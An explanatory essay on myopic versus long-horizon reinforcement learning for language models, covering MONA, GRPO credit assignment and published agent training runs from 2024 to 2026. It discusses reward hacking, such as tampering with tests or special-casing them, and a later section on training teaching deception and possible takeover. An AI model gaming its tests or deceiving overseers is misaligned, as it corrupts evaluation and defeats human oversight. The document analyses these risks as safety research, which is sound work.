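# What the 2024–2026 turn to long-horizon reinforcement learning shows about the cost of myopic training

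## Short and long horizons in training

Myopic training credits each step an AI system takes only for the reward that arrives with that step, not for later reward. It is a restricted form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model acts, a person or program scores the behavior, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Ordinary RL lets an early step earn credit for a success many steps later. AI safety researchers are interested in myopic training because it gives a system less incentive to learn schemes that increase later reward, including schemes for corrupting its own evaluation. The standing objection is that this must reduce capability, since a system that isn't trained to look ahead may do badly at tasks that require it.

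Between 2024 and 2026, AI developers went from training chat models mostly on single replies to using RL on long reasoning, coding agents and tasks that run for hours. This change seems to bear on the objection. Some observers take it as evidence that developers judged short-horizon training to give up too much. Others credit the gains of those years to rewards that a program can check, more computing power, or imitation among rivals. The dispute is hard to follow because people use "horizon" for at least three different quantities, only one of which myopic training shortens.

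### How a score changes a model

A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. In RL terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action given everything in its context so far. A step is one action plus any response to it. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score. The reward is a number that a person, another model or a program assigns to a step or to the whole attempt. After a batch of rollouts, the policy update adjusts the model's weights so that actions from high-scoring attempts become slightly more probable and actions from low-scoring attempts slightly less. The process then repeats with the updated model.

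Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the cycle with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and over many episodes it settles on a sensible rule. When the room is at 60°F, the thermostat earns nothing at that moment whether it turns the heater on or leaves it off, because the room is still cold. Turning the heater on earns points only several steps later, once the room has warmed, so training has to credit those points to the earlier action.

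The standard device for this is the discounted return, the total that RL tries to make large from step t onward:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … = Σ γ^k · r_(t+k)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, k is the number of steps ahead, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of the effective horizon. This is 100 steps at γ = 0.99, ten steps at 0.9, and one step at 0. At γ = 1 the sum is infinite, and an action gets credit for rewards through the end of the episode.

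Language models often get a much sparser signal than the thermostat does, namely one score when the whole attempt is over. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, spreads this score over the attempt in a very simple way. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward is still to come at each token. GRPO drops the second network and compares attempts with each other. For each question the model writes a group of replies (64 in the original work). A scorer gives each reply i a reward R_i. The algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

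A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

The result, A_i, is the reply's advantage, and every token in the reply receives it. The update raises or lowers each token's probability accordingly, with a limit on how far one update can move it and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Under the scoring rule in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a reply to a math problem gets 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. If one reply in a group of four is right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right reply gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the right reply contains a mistake that the model corrected halfway through, the tokens of that mistake get the same +1.73. If all four replies are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the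 model learns nothing from the group.

Every token in a reply gets the same credit, but the amount can depend on the reply's length. The original formula divides each reply's contribution by its length, so a token in a 1,000-token reply moves the model a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token reply with the same advantage. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most RL software libraries have adopted a version that weights all tokens in the group alike. Neither version discounts credit for distance from the final answer, so the first token in a reply gets as much credit as the last.

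*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with a score for each step of the reasoning. In this variant, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step and all later ones. Keeping only the score from the token's own step would make the variant myopic, without requiring any change to the model, the questions or the scorer.

### Three horizons

Episode length is how many tokens, turns or hours one rollout may take. The optimization horizon is how many later steps' rewards count when training reinforces a given step. The task horizon is the length of the tasks the finished model can complete, usually measured by the time a skilled human would need. News about "long-horizon training" tends to treat these as the same thing. They often change together in practice, but each can change without the others.

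In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), for instance, an agent takes N turns in an environment and then receives a single score between 0 and 1 for how well it completed the task. Credit for that score covers all N turns. A developer could instead have someone judge each turn when it happens and reinforce it on that judgment alone. The episode would still last N turns, but the optimization horizon would be one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a myopic training method of that name, made this kind of comparison. Both arms used the same episodes and rewards, and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions.

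Task horizon can grow while the other two stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues point out that next-token prediction produces models that write coherent paragraphs, even though the training includes no paragraph-level reward. Similarly, a developer who applies the same RL recipe to a stronger base model may get a system that handles longer tasks. A longer episode also does not guarantee a longer task horizon, since a model can spend tens of thousands of tokens on a puzzle that takes a person ten minutes.

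Developers trained the chat models of the early 2020s with short episodes and short optimization horizons, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and RL tunes the chat model to score well with the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the training setup as a "bandit environment" in which the model receives a customer prompt and writes one response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formalizes this as a decision problem with a horizon of T = 1, compared with T > 1 for agents that act, observe and act again. The reply has no influence on the next prompt, which comes from a fixed dataset. If a model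 answers a vague request with a clarifying question that would have led to a much better answer two turns later, single-reply training gives the question no credit for that answer. The question can score well only if the raters happened to value such questions.

RLHF can be myopic across replies even with no discounting. Lambert notes that RLHF implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1, but this discount runs over the tokens inside one reply. Setting it to 1 makes the algorithm treat all of those tokens as parts of a single action, so the optimization horizon is one reply, however many tokens it contains.

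Reasoning models make this complication worse. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as something that ends with a reward or with a response from the environment. On that definition, a 30,000-token chain of reasoning that calls no tools and gets one score at the end is a single step. RL on it is formally myopic, even though the opening tokens get credit for an answer that comes much later. A coding agent that repeatedly runs a command and reads the output takes many steps. So the move to long reasoning mainly made steps longer, while the move to agents increased their number. Even the method's developers don't always draw the boundary in the same place. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that strange text in a chain of thought could in principle be a multi-step form of reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers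 did not intend), which treats one chain of thought as several steps. Whether a training run is myopic therefore depends on what counts as a step, and for most purposes here the natural choice is one reply or one action in an environment.

Developers also choose the step size. Lindner gave the example of an agent doing a research task. A developer might let it work for a day and score the final result, or let it work for an hour and score whether the approach looks good. He would choose the largest step within which the model could not do irrecoverable harm, because larger steps leave more room to find good strategies. In the same conversation, he called RLHF as currently practiced "kind of MONA already" because it optimizes a single response.

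### Two sources of foresight

Myopic training sets γ = 0, or equivalently cuts the optimization horizon to one step. The resulting policy picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. This is useless for the thermostat in the cold room because on and off both earn zero, so training has no basis for favoring either.

The remedy is to change the reward. *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah that shares the paper's short title, distinguishes two ways an RL-trained system can come to take the future into account. In the usual way, foresight-via-optimization, the training procedure adds up actual later rewards and credits them to earlier actions. In foresight-via-reward, the overseer judges that an action will be useful later and rewards it immediately. For example, an engineer who knows how heaters work could reward the thermostat for switching on in a cold room, without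 waiting to read the thermometer.

In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), all foresight comes from the reward. At each step, the agent maximizes r^I + r^A, where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model, and can base the estimate on the agent's own explanation of its action, a large forecasting exercise or thousands of hours of research. The estimate must not use what actually happened after the action, because the outcome would then influence training through the approval, and the agent could again be rewarded for plans that work in ways nobody understood.

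Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from strict to loose, by how much information about outcomes each one uses. In the strictest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves from that point and approves only of actions that would help them do it. In a looser version, which the paper's main experiments use, the overseer predicts how useful an action is, assuming the agent will continue the task. In the loosest, the overseer actually runs the whole episode, observes the final reward and does the same calculation as RL, so the training is ordinary RL.

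Training that scores each step, commonly called process supervision, is myopic only if later scores don't reinforce earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues treat that choice as nearly independent of what the overseer looks at. Lindner told Filan that people who apply process supervision to reasoning models typically reward individual steps but still optimize the sum of the rewards. An early step can then be reinforced for setting up high scores on later ones.

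Training can also use horizons between one step and the full episode. A discount factor gives later rewards gradually less weight. The M-step version of MONA counts rewards from the next M steps at or near full weight, and anything later counts only through the overseer's approval. A longer horizon usually brings more reward, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the best path and earns 91, while a two-step agent pursues a second reward and ends at −91. Only perfect optimization over the full episode guarantees the highest total reward.

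### The cost of myopia

The cost of myopia is the performance lost by shortening the optimization horizon while compute, data and reward information stay equal. If the long-horizon run also uses ten times the compute or trains on harder problems, part of the gap between the runs comes from those differences. Reward information is the hardest of the three to keep equal. A coding agent trained on a final score from unit tests will probably beat a chat model trained on readers' impressions of single replies, but the two differ both in optimization horizon and in whether anyone checked that the code runs.

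A comparison at equal compute has to count the overseer's work. Lindner told Filan that myopic training saves some computation because it sends less credit back to earlier steps, but agreed that collecting the approval probably outweighs that saving. But he also said that in some of the team's experiments, good first steps were easier to discover under MONA, and the agent then explored from better starting points.

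A two-step example shows how myopic training can lose reward. A coding agent receives a bug report. Option A is to write a test that reproduces the bug before changing any code, which earns a reward of 0.2 now and 0.9 at the next step. Option B is to patch the visible symptom, which earns 0.5 now and 0.4 at the next step. The second reward depends only on which option the agent chose first.

| What counts when training credits the first step | Option A | Option B | Choice | Reward lost |
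|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reward, γ = 1 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | A | 0 |
| Immediate reward only, γ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | B | 0.2 |
| Immediate reward plus approval, forecasts 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A | 0 |
| Immediate reward plus approval, forecasts 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | B | 0.2 |

With discounting, the two options tie when 0.2 + 0.9γ = 0.5 + 0.4γ, which gives γ = 0.6. A has the higher discounted return when γ is above 0.6, and B does when it is below. At γ = 0.6 the effective horizon is 2.5 steps, so in this case shortening the horizon reduces total reward only if it falls below 2.5 steps, and the loss is then 0.2.

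GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation when it computes advantages, so training on immediate reward alone can push the model toward the worse option as hard as full credit would push it toward the better one. For example, in a group of four rollouts where two begin with A and two with B, the total rewards under full credit average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the A rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the B rollouts −1. Under immediate reward alone, the first-step rewards average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the A rollouts get −1 and the B rollouts +1.

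Most of the argument about MONA rests on the last two rows of the table. An overseer who forecasts 0.8 for A instead of the true 0.9 does no harm, because A still comes out ahead. With B's forecast at 0.4, any forecast above 0.7 for A is enough. If the overseer forecasts only 0.6 for A, the agent ends up with B and loses the full 0.2. Overrating B can do the same damage. Myopic training with approval therefore loses performance mainly when the overseer cannot foresee that a plan is good, and ordinary forecasting errors matter only when they reverse a ranking.

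All this assumes that the 0.9 measures real performance. If the agent could get 0.9 after option A only by tampering with the tests, then losing that reward would be an improvement. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent will often look worse than one trained with ordinary RL and equivalent supervision, "almost by definition", because only ordinary RL optimizes the total of the measured rewards. The lower total reflects worse performance only to the extent that the rewards measure performance accurately.

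Two theorems in the paper relate a MONA agent's performance to the source of its approval. If the approval equals the true future value under the best possible policy, a perfectly optimized MONA agent is itself optimal, so myopic training loses no performance. If the approval comes instead from an imperfect expert's value estimates, the agent does at least as well as the expert, since it improves on the expert's choice at every step. The theorems don't establish how much better than the expert it can do, or how far it falls short of ordinary RL.

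The usual example of a plan beyond the overseer's foresight is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that the example is so clear, because Lee did not dismiss the move when he came back to the board and the commentators thought it unusual but not a mistake. He thought some openings that Go programs later discovered were better examples, but that even their purpose is often clear to someone looking ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200 moves. Lindner replied that evaluating a move is easier than inventing one. A team of experts who debated each move might approve many that none of them would have thought of, so a myopic agent could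 become much stronger than its overseers while still missing some exceptional moves.

They disagree about a quantity, and Filan suggested measuring it by training a Go program myopically, with a strong amateur's (5-dan) position judgments as the approval, and seeing how much stronger than the amateur it becomes.

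## How training horizons grew from 2024 to 2026

Seven systems mark the main stages of the change. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's deep research (February 2025) learned to search the web and write reports. OpenAI's GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max (November 2025) and Composer 2 (March 2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, learned to continue programming jobs that had outgrown their context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. KLong (February 2026), from researchers at the National University of Singapore and four other universities, learned to reproduce research papers. Alibaba used the training software QwenGyre (October 2026) to teach its Qwen models to build whole code repositories.

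Some developers published much more about their training than others. In the table, "not disclosed" means that a developer did not publish the information about its training runs, even if it described what the finished model can do.

| System | What one rollout contained | How long it ran | How reward was credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | A chain of thought and an answer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
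| R1 | A question, a chain of thought and an answer | Up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 (for the precursor R1-Zero) | One score for the whole reply, shared by every token |
| Deep research | A research question, with web searches and other tool use | Not disclosed (5 to 30 minutes in the product) | A model graded the response; division of credit among steps not disclosed |
| GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max | A task that could span several contexts | Not disclosed (over 24 hours in tests of the finished model) | Not disclosed |
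| KLong | An attempt to reproduce a research paper | Up to 2 hours, then 4, then 6 | A judge model's score for the code, compared with the average for the same task |
| Composer 2 | A coding task, in stretches joined by the model's own summaries | Time not disclosed; hundreds of actions on hard tasks | The final reward, given to every token in the chain |
| QwenGyre | The building of a code repository, including work by sub-agents | 1.93 hours on average for a smaller model; about 700,000 tokens for a larger one | One score for the attempt, passed on to at most five selected paths |

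OpenAI made most of these changes early, but its rows have the most gaps. Most of the usable detail comes from developers that followed it.

### From one long step to many steps

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's post introducing o1, credits large-scale RL with teaching the model to use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Soon after the release, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about how this training worked.

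DeepSeek published much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using GRPO on questions with checkable answers. A reply earned one score for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek also tried scoring the reasoning steps separately, without success. It let R1-Zero, an experimental precursor, write up to 32,768 tokens per reply during training and later doubled the limit.

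These replies were far longer than the chat replies of a few years earlier, so people who date long-horizon training from o1, as many do, seem right about episode length. But by Farquhar and colleagues' definition each reply was still a single step, so R1's training on such questions was as myopic as RLHF. o1 and R1 are weak evidence about the value of passing credit from later steps to earlier ones, since their training, as far as anyone has described it, had no later steps.

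Deep research is the first of the seven whose rollouts clearly have many steps. The model has to read the pages each search returns before it decides what to do next. OpenAI's launch announcement describes end-to-end RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, and its *Deep research System Card* (2025) describes using a model to grade responses against known answers or, for open-ended questions, a rubric. "End-to-end" suggests that the grade for the finished response also reinforced the searches behind it, but this is an inference because OpenAI did not explain how it divided the credit.

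OpenAI extended training past the context limit with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's first model trained to work across several contexts. It does this through compaction, which replaces a long working context with a summary so that the model can continue. The *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) lists some of the software tasks in its training: creating pull requests (proposed changes to a code base), reviewing code, building web interfaces and answering questions. Many such tasks take a person well under a day, so the list doesn't imply very long rollouts.

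The best-known figure for this model comes from internal tests rather than training. OpenAI reported that the model had worked on one assignment for more than 24 hours, but The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the company shared no details of the workloads. Alibaba later published a similar demonstration with more detail. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* reports that the finished Qwen3.7-Max spent about 35 hours speeding up a low-level routine for a chip design that, according to the Qwen team, it had not encountered in training. It made 1,158 tool calls and ended with code about ten times as fast as the original. A finished model can keep working for much longer than any rollout in its training, so a 35-hour demonstration doesn't set even a lower bound on the length of the training episodes.

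### Training a model to summarize its own work

Cursor's account of its method is unusually clear about where the reward goes. According to Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a rollout proceeds as follows:

1. Composer works on a coding task until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens.
2. The training software inserts a request to summarize the context so far.
3. Composer thinks about what to keep, in a scratch space, and writes a condensed version.
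4. It continues from the condensed version, which also carries the state of the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. The cycle repeats if the context fills up again.
5. When the task is over, the final reward goes to every token the model produced in the whole chain, including the summaries.

A summary is a good example of an action whose value all comes later. Suppose two rollouts of one task reach the token limit at the same point. In one, the summary includes the fact that a certain library call crashes the program. In the other it doesn't, so the model tries the call again, wastes its remaining effort and fails the tests. Neither summary is rewarded when the model writes it, but training applies each rollout's final reward to its summary, making the tokens of the first more likely and those of the second less likely. The method is crude, because an excellent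 summary in a rollout that fails for an unrelated reason becomes less likely along with everything else in that rollout.

In a myopic version of this training, an overseer would read each summary, predict how well the model could continue from it, and reward it immediately. A careful overseer would probably notice that the crash was missing, but would find it harder to tell whether the exact name of a configuration file will matter a hundred actions later. The final reward carries information about this that the overseer may lack.

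Cassano and Rush report that self-summarization reduced the error from compaction by 50% on hard software tasks from CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark. They compared trained summaries with prompted ones, so the result is limited evidence for long-horizon training. The baseline used a carefully tuned prompt of several thousand tokens, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. The trained version used a prompt that was little more than a request to summarize the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. They tested both with summaries triggered at 80,000 tokens and at 40,000.

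Neither arm trained summaries with a short optimization horizon. The result shows that training the summaries works better than writing instructions for them, but a myopic method with good approval might have achieved the same improvement. The 50% reduction applies only to the error that compaction causes. If prompted summaries lowered the model's benchmark score by six points, trained ones would lower it by three, and all its other failures would remain.

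In an example from Cassano and Rush, an early research checkpoint of Composer worked for 170 turns on making the game Doom run on a simulated MIPS processor. The task comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of problems that agents solve at a command line. The model condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. In one summary, it listed the parts it had built and the errors it had fixed, noted that no image had appeared yet, and suggested what to try next. It eventually solved the problem, which several powerful models had failed in the official results. This is a single success that the developer picked.

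### Rollouts that last for hours

Two papers from 2026 report how long their training rollouts ran. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model mainly for PaperBench, a benchmark on which an agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce it. They note that earlier work on long-horizon agents mostly used contexts of around 32,000 tokens or tasks of 20 to 200 turns. A full PaperBench attempt can take about 12 hours, which was too long for RL, so they stopped each rollout after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. A judge model graded the code against a rubric, a tree of specific requirements for a successful reproduction.

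Before any RL, they had the model imitate thousands of long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic. These attempts didn't fit in the context either. Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the reading of the paper at the start of every piece. The score rose at each stage:

| Training so far | PaperBench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General supervised training | 38.63 | |
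| Plus imitation of long attempts | 55.92 | 17.29 |
| Plus RL with a 2-hour limit | 57.29 | 1.37 |
| Plus RL with a 4-hour limit | 58.65 | 1.36 |
| Plus RL with a 6-hour limit | 62.59 | 3.94 |

About 72% of the total gain came from imitation, which uses no reward from the environment. Imitation also lengthened the model's average attempt from 115 turns to 733, and from about an hour and a half to nearly nine hours. The model could therefore already work for longer than any RL stage allowed.

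Liu and colleagues attribute the later gains to longer limits, which they say help the agent handle delayed rewards. This may be right, but the stages ran in sequence, so the model with the six-hour limit had also had the most training. A longer limit also changes what the judge grades. A model that tends to work for nine hours has probably left much of its code unfinished after two, and a grade for unfinished code is a poorer guide to the final result. A separate run with more training at the two-hour limit would help show whether the extra training explains the gains, but it would not settle whether grading more finished code does.

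The RL stages made a smaller difference on other benchmarks. After RL, the model solved 314 of 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real code, up from 304. On a hard subset of Terminal-Bench, its score rose from 7 to 8 out of 48. The clearest gain was on a security benchmark, where successes rose from 15 to 23 out of 300.

It is also unclear how far back credit reached in KLong's training. For RL, Liu and colleagues again split each rollout into overlapping pieces and compare each piece's score with the average over all pieces for the same task. Their formulas give each piece its own version of the code and its own score. If the judge graded the code as it stood at the end of each piece, an early piece got no credit for what later pieces added. The optimization horizon would then be only about one context long, several times shorter than KLong's training episodes,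 which are among the longest published. However, they also describe a backlog at the judge because most rollouts hit the time limit together, which suggests that each rollout was graded only once, at the end.

The main task in *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is to build a software repository from a written description. The model works through Claude Code, an Anthropic harness (the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its context). During one attempt, the model may start sub-agents with their own contexts, and the harness may compact the history several times, so the record of an attempt is a tree with many branches. When the attempt ends, a separate model, Qwen 3.7-Max, scores the code with independently written tests. An attempt that runs out of time can still get a score for the part it completed.

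The credit rule is close to plain GRPO, with 16 attempts at each task. From each attempt, the training software selects at most five paths through the tree, prioritizing the main agent's work over sub-agents' work, and work on the task over summaries. Every selected path gets the advantage of the whole attempt, so a command in the first minute gets the same credit as one two hours later. Wang and colleagues average over the tokens within an attempt so that an attempt with many branches doesn't count more than one with few.

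A model with 122 billion parameters took 1.93 hours per attempt on average. Each update used 32 tasks with 16 attempts each, so the 48 updates required about 24,600 attempts, or more than five years of agent time run in parallel. The larger Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, was slower, and for 61.1% of its tasks the longest of the 16 attempts lasted at least four hours. The 48 updates took 75 hours, and the model's pass rate on the repository benchmark rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

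The longest attempts are the least likely to contribute to training, because Wang and colleagues discard any attempt that uses up its total time budget before it has a valid score. This happened to fewer than 1% of attempts by the smaller model. For the larger model, they report that the longest attempt ended this way in 38.2% of tasks. The attempts that training reinforced were therefore somewhat shorter than the distribution of running times suggests.

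The six-point gain is the difference between Qwen 3.8's scores before and after training. The paper's controlled comparisons test ways of scheduling the processors. QwenGyre reached training scores similar to those of two older arrangements in less time, using the same tasks and the same rule for assigning credit. Nobody trained a version in which each action's reward came only from an immediate judgment of that action, so the paper doesn't estimate how a shorter optimization horizon would have affected performance.

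A single number also gives little information about hundreds of separate decisions. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents and concluded that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer. The usual response in those papers is to produce denser signals for individual steps. Longer episodes therefore did not always bring complete reliance on final outcomes, because many researchers were trying to move feedback closer to each action. As with process supervision in general, this does not by itself make their training myopic.

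### Days, weeks and a month at most

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that the company trained for long-running tasks. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about unit distances. The post says that long-running models act on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks". OpenAI does not say how long the training rollouts were or how it assigned reward, so the training episodes may not have been that long.

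According to the post, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts, and that training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The company did this training while strengthening its safeguards, after it had paused internal access because of unwanted behavior. The finding suggests that some habits learned on shorter work did not fully carry over to longer work. It does not show whether correcting this required credit from distant outcomes, because an overseer can see immediately when a model breaks an earlier instruction.

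Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the blog post on MONA, gave a rough upper limit in an interview released in June 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. He said developers would not do RL on year-long trajectories, but might do it on trajectories of "a week or a month at most". A week is about 87 times as long as the average rollout of the smaller model in *QwenGyre*.

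Shah was making a forecast, and stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Google. He also made the forecast earlier than the release date suggests. The host, Rob Wiblin, notes that they recorded part of the conversation before Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The remark is therefore poor evidence of what Google DeepMind or anyone else was running by the summer.

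It was meant to answer some researchers' worry that flawed feedback will accidentally teach AI systems to deceive people, and that such systems may then try to seize power. Shah agreed that training might teach deception. But if the rollouts last a week, he thinks the default expectation should be a system that looks for ways to get a high score by the end of the week. Taking over the world would serve much longer-term goals, which such training would not directly reinforce. This is the reasoning behind myopic training, applied to a week instead of a single step. He granted that short-horizon deception might generalize to longer tasks, and said he knew of no argument that rules this out.

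### The gains over the same period

Models became much better at long tasks over the same period. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by timing skilled people on mostly software tasks, then giving the tasks to a model and estimating the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about 12 hours.

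The estimates are imprecise, especially for the strongest models. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

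METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it gave the model's task horizon only as "at least 16 hours". The series therefore can't show whether task horizons kept growing at the same rate in the months when training rollouts of several hours became public.

The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. In January, METR estimated that task horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and roughly every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months using METR's stricter measure, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat the trend as a reported measurement, not a settled law, because it is uncertain how well the tasks represent messier real work.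 They also point out that the harness, the software around the model, often limits how long a task an agent can finish, so the same model does better with a better harness. Some of the growth in task horizons could therefore have happened without any change in training.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best scores were 125.8 for GPT-4, 142.3 for o1 (the full version of December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the top score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

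The estimated break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released the first preview of o1, which is some evidence against the idea that RL on long reasoning, let alone on long agent tasks, started the acceleration. RL could still have started it, because the estimated date is probably uncertain by several months, and fitting two connected straight lines to a series with a sudden jump tends to put the bend before the jump. But other causes already present in early 2024 may also explain the acceleration, and developers were increasing the computing power they used for RL during much of the later period.

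The index shows no obvious second acceleration after that. Using data through September 2026, Epoch estimates growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, close to its earlier estimate of 15. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16. Over the same two years, published training rollouts went from a single long reply to hours of work with tools. The longer rollouts may have been needed to keep progress steady as older sources of improvement ran out, but steady growth is equally consistent with their having added little.

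## Three readings of the shift

The argument from developers' behavior is nearly as old as MONA. In January 2025, a commenter under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues asked how the method would train a general-purpose agent that operates a computer. The commenter was apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, though the replies call him only Daniel. He imagined a trillion small actions, with models using 10,000 tokens to debate each one before a judge scored it. He then objected by asking why companies hadn't already done this if it works for capabilities.

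Rohin Shah answered that he works at an AGI lab and would not speculate publicly about its reasons. But he said no AGI lab was "anywhere close to being Rohin-efficient", meaning that he could suggest ways for any of them to achieve its goals better, even its capability goals alone. Companies may therefore neglect a method that would have worked.

Shah added that companies had little reason to use MONA at the time. MONA protects against multi-step reward hacking but lowers measured reward, and Shah thought there was not much serious reward hacking of any kind. A developer that expects no benefit from a method will pass it over whether it lowers performance by 1% or 30%.

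This second explanation has become weaker. In the 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that RL now makes models reward hack a lot, and Shah disputed only the implications. Yet none of the developers discussed above has said that it trains with MONA. This is some evidence that the cost of myopic training is not trivial, but MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as code that special-cases each test.

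Shah sometimes argues from companies' behavior himself. When another commenter suggested asking a fixed overseer model to choose the actions, he replied that someone would have released such a product long ago if it were that simple. The two replies are compatible. Many companies would have tried an obvious and profitable idea, so its absence from the market suggests that it failed, but they are much less likely to have tried MONA.

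### Myopia costs too much

The most direct reading of the shift is that developers moved to long horizons because training on short ones sacrificed too much capability. Developers can run comparisons that outsiders don't see, and they accepted much slower training to make the change. In *QwenGyre*, the smaller model's average attempt took almost two hours and received one score at the end. A developer that could get an equally good agent by scoring short exchanges would save most of that time, so the choice to use long attempts suggests that they produce better agents.

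Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* offers one possible reading of the shift. It compares Tool AIs, which make predictions or recommendations for people to act on, with Agent AIs, which learn through RL and act for themselves. It predicts that agents will be both more intelligent and more economically valuable.

The economic argument is that users want results more than advice, and that having people approve a system's actions slows it down. If human checks take half of each decision's time in a trading system, removing every other delay can at most double its speed. The checks can also make decisions worse. In chess tournaments that paired people with programs, people at first improved play by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

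This argument is about who acts, while myopia is about how training assigns credit. A MONA agent needs an overseer only during training, so the speed limit applies then, when a person or another system must judge every step, but not once the agent is trained and can act alone. The chess example is a bigger problem for MONA, because an overseer much weaker than the agent may rate its best moves poorly.

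Gwern gives a short proof of the claim about intelligence. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does. It therefore performs at least as well as the tool, and better where actions help. By the same reasoning, a perfectly optimized long-horizon policy cannot earn less reward than a myopic one.

The proof compares the best possible version of each system, which no developer has. Gwern says it holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when actions are useless and "a distant enough horizon to pay for the exploration". With a fixed budget, a developer gets an imperfect policy whichever system it trains, and the policy trained on distant outcomes could be worse if credit for those outcomes is very noisy.

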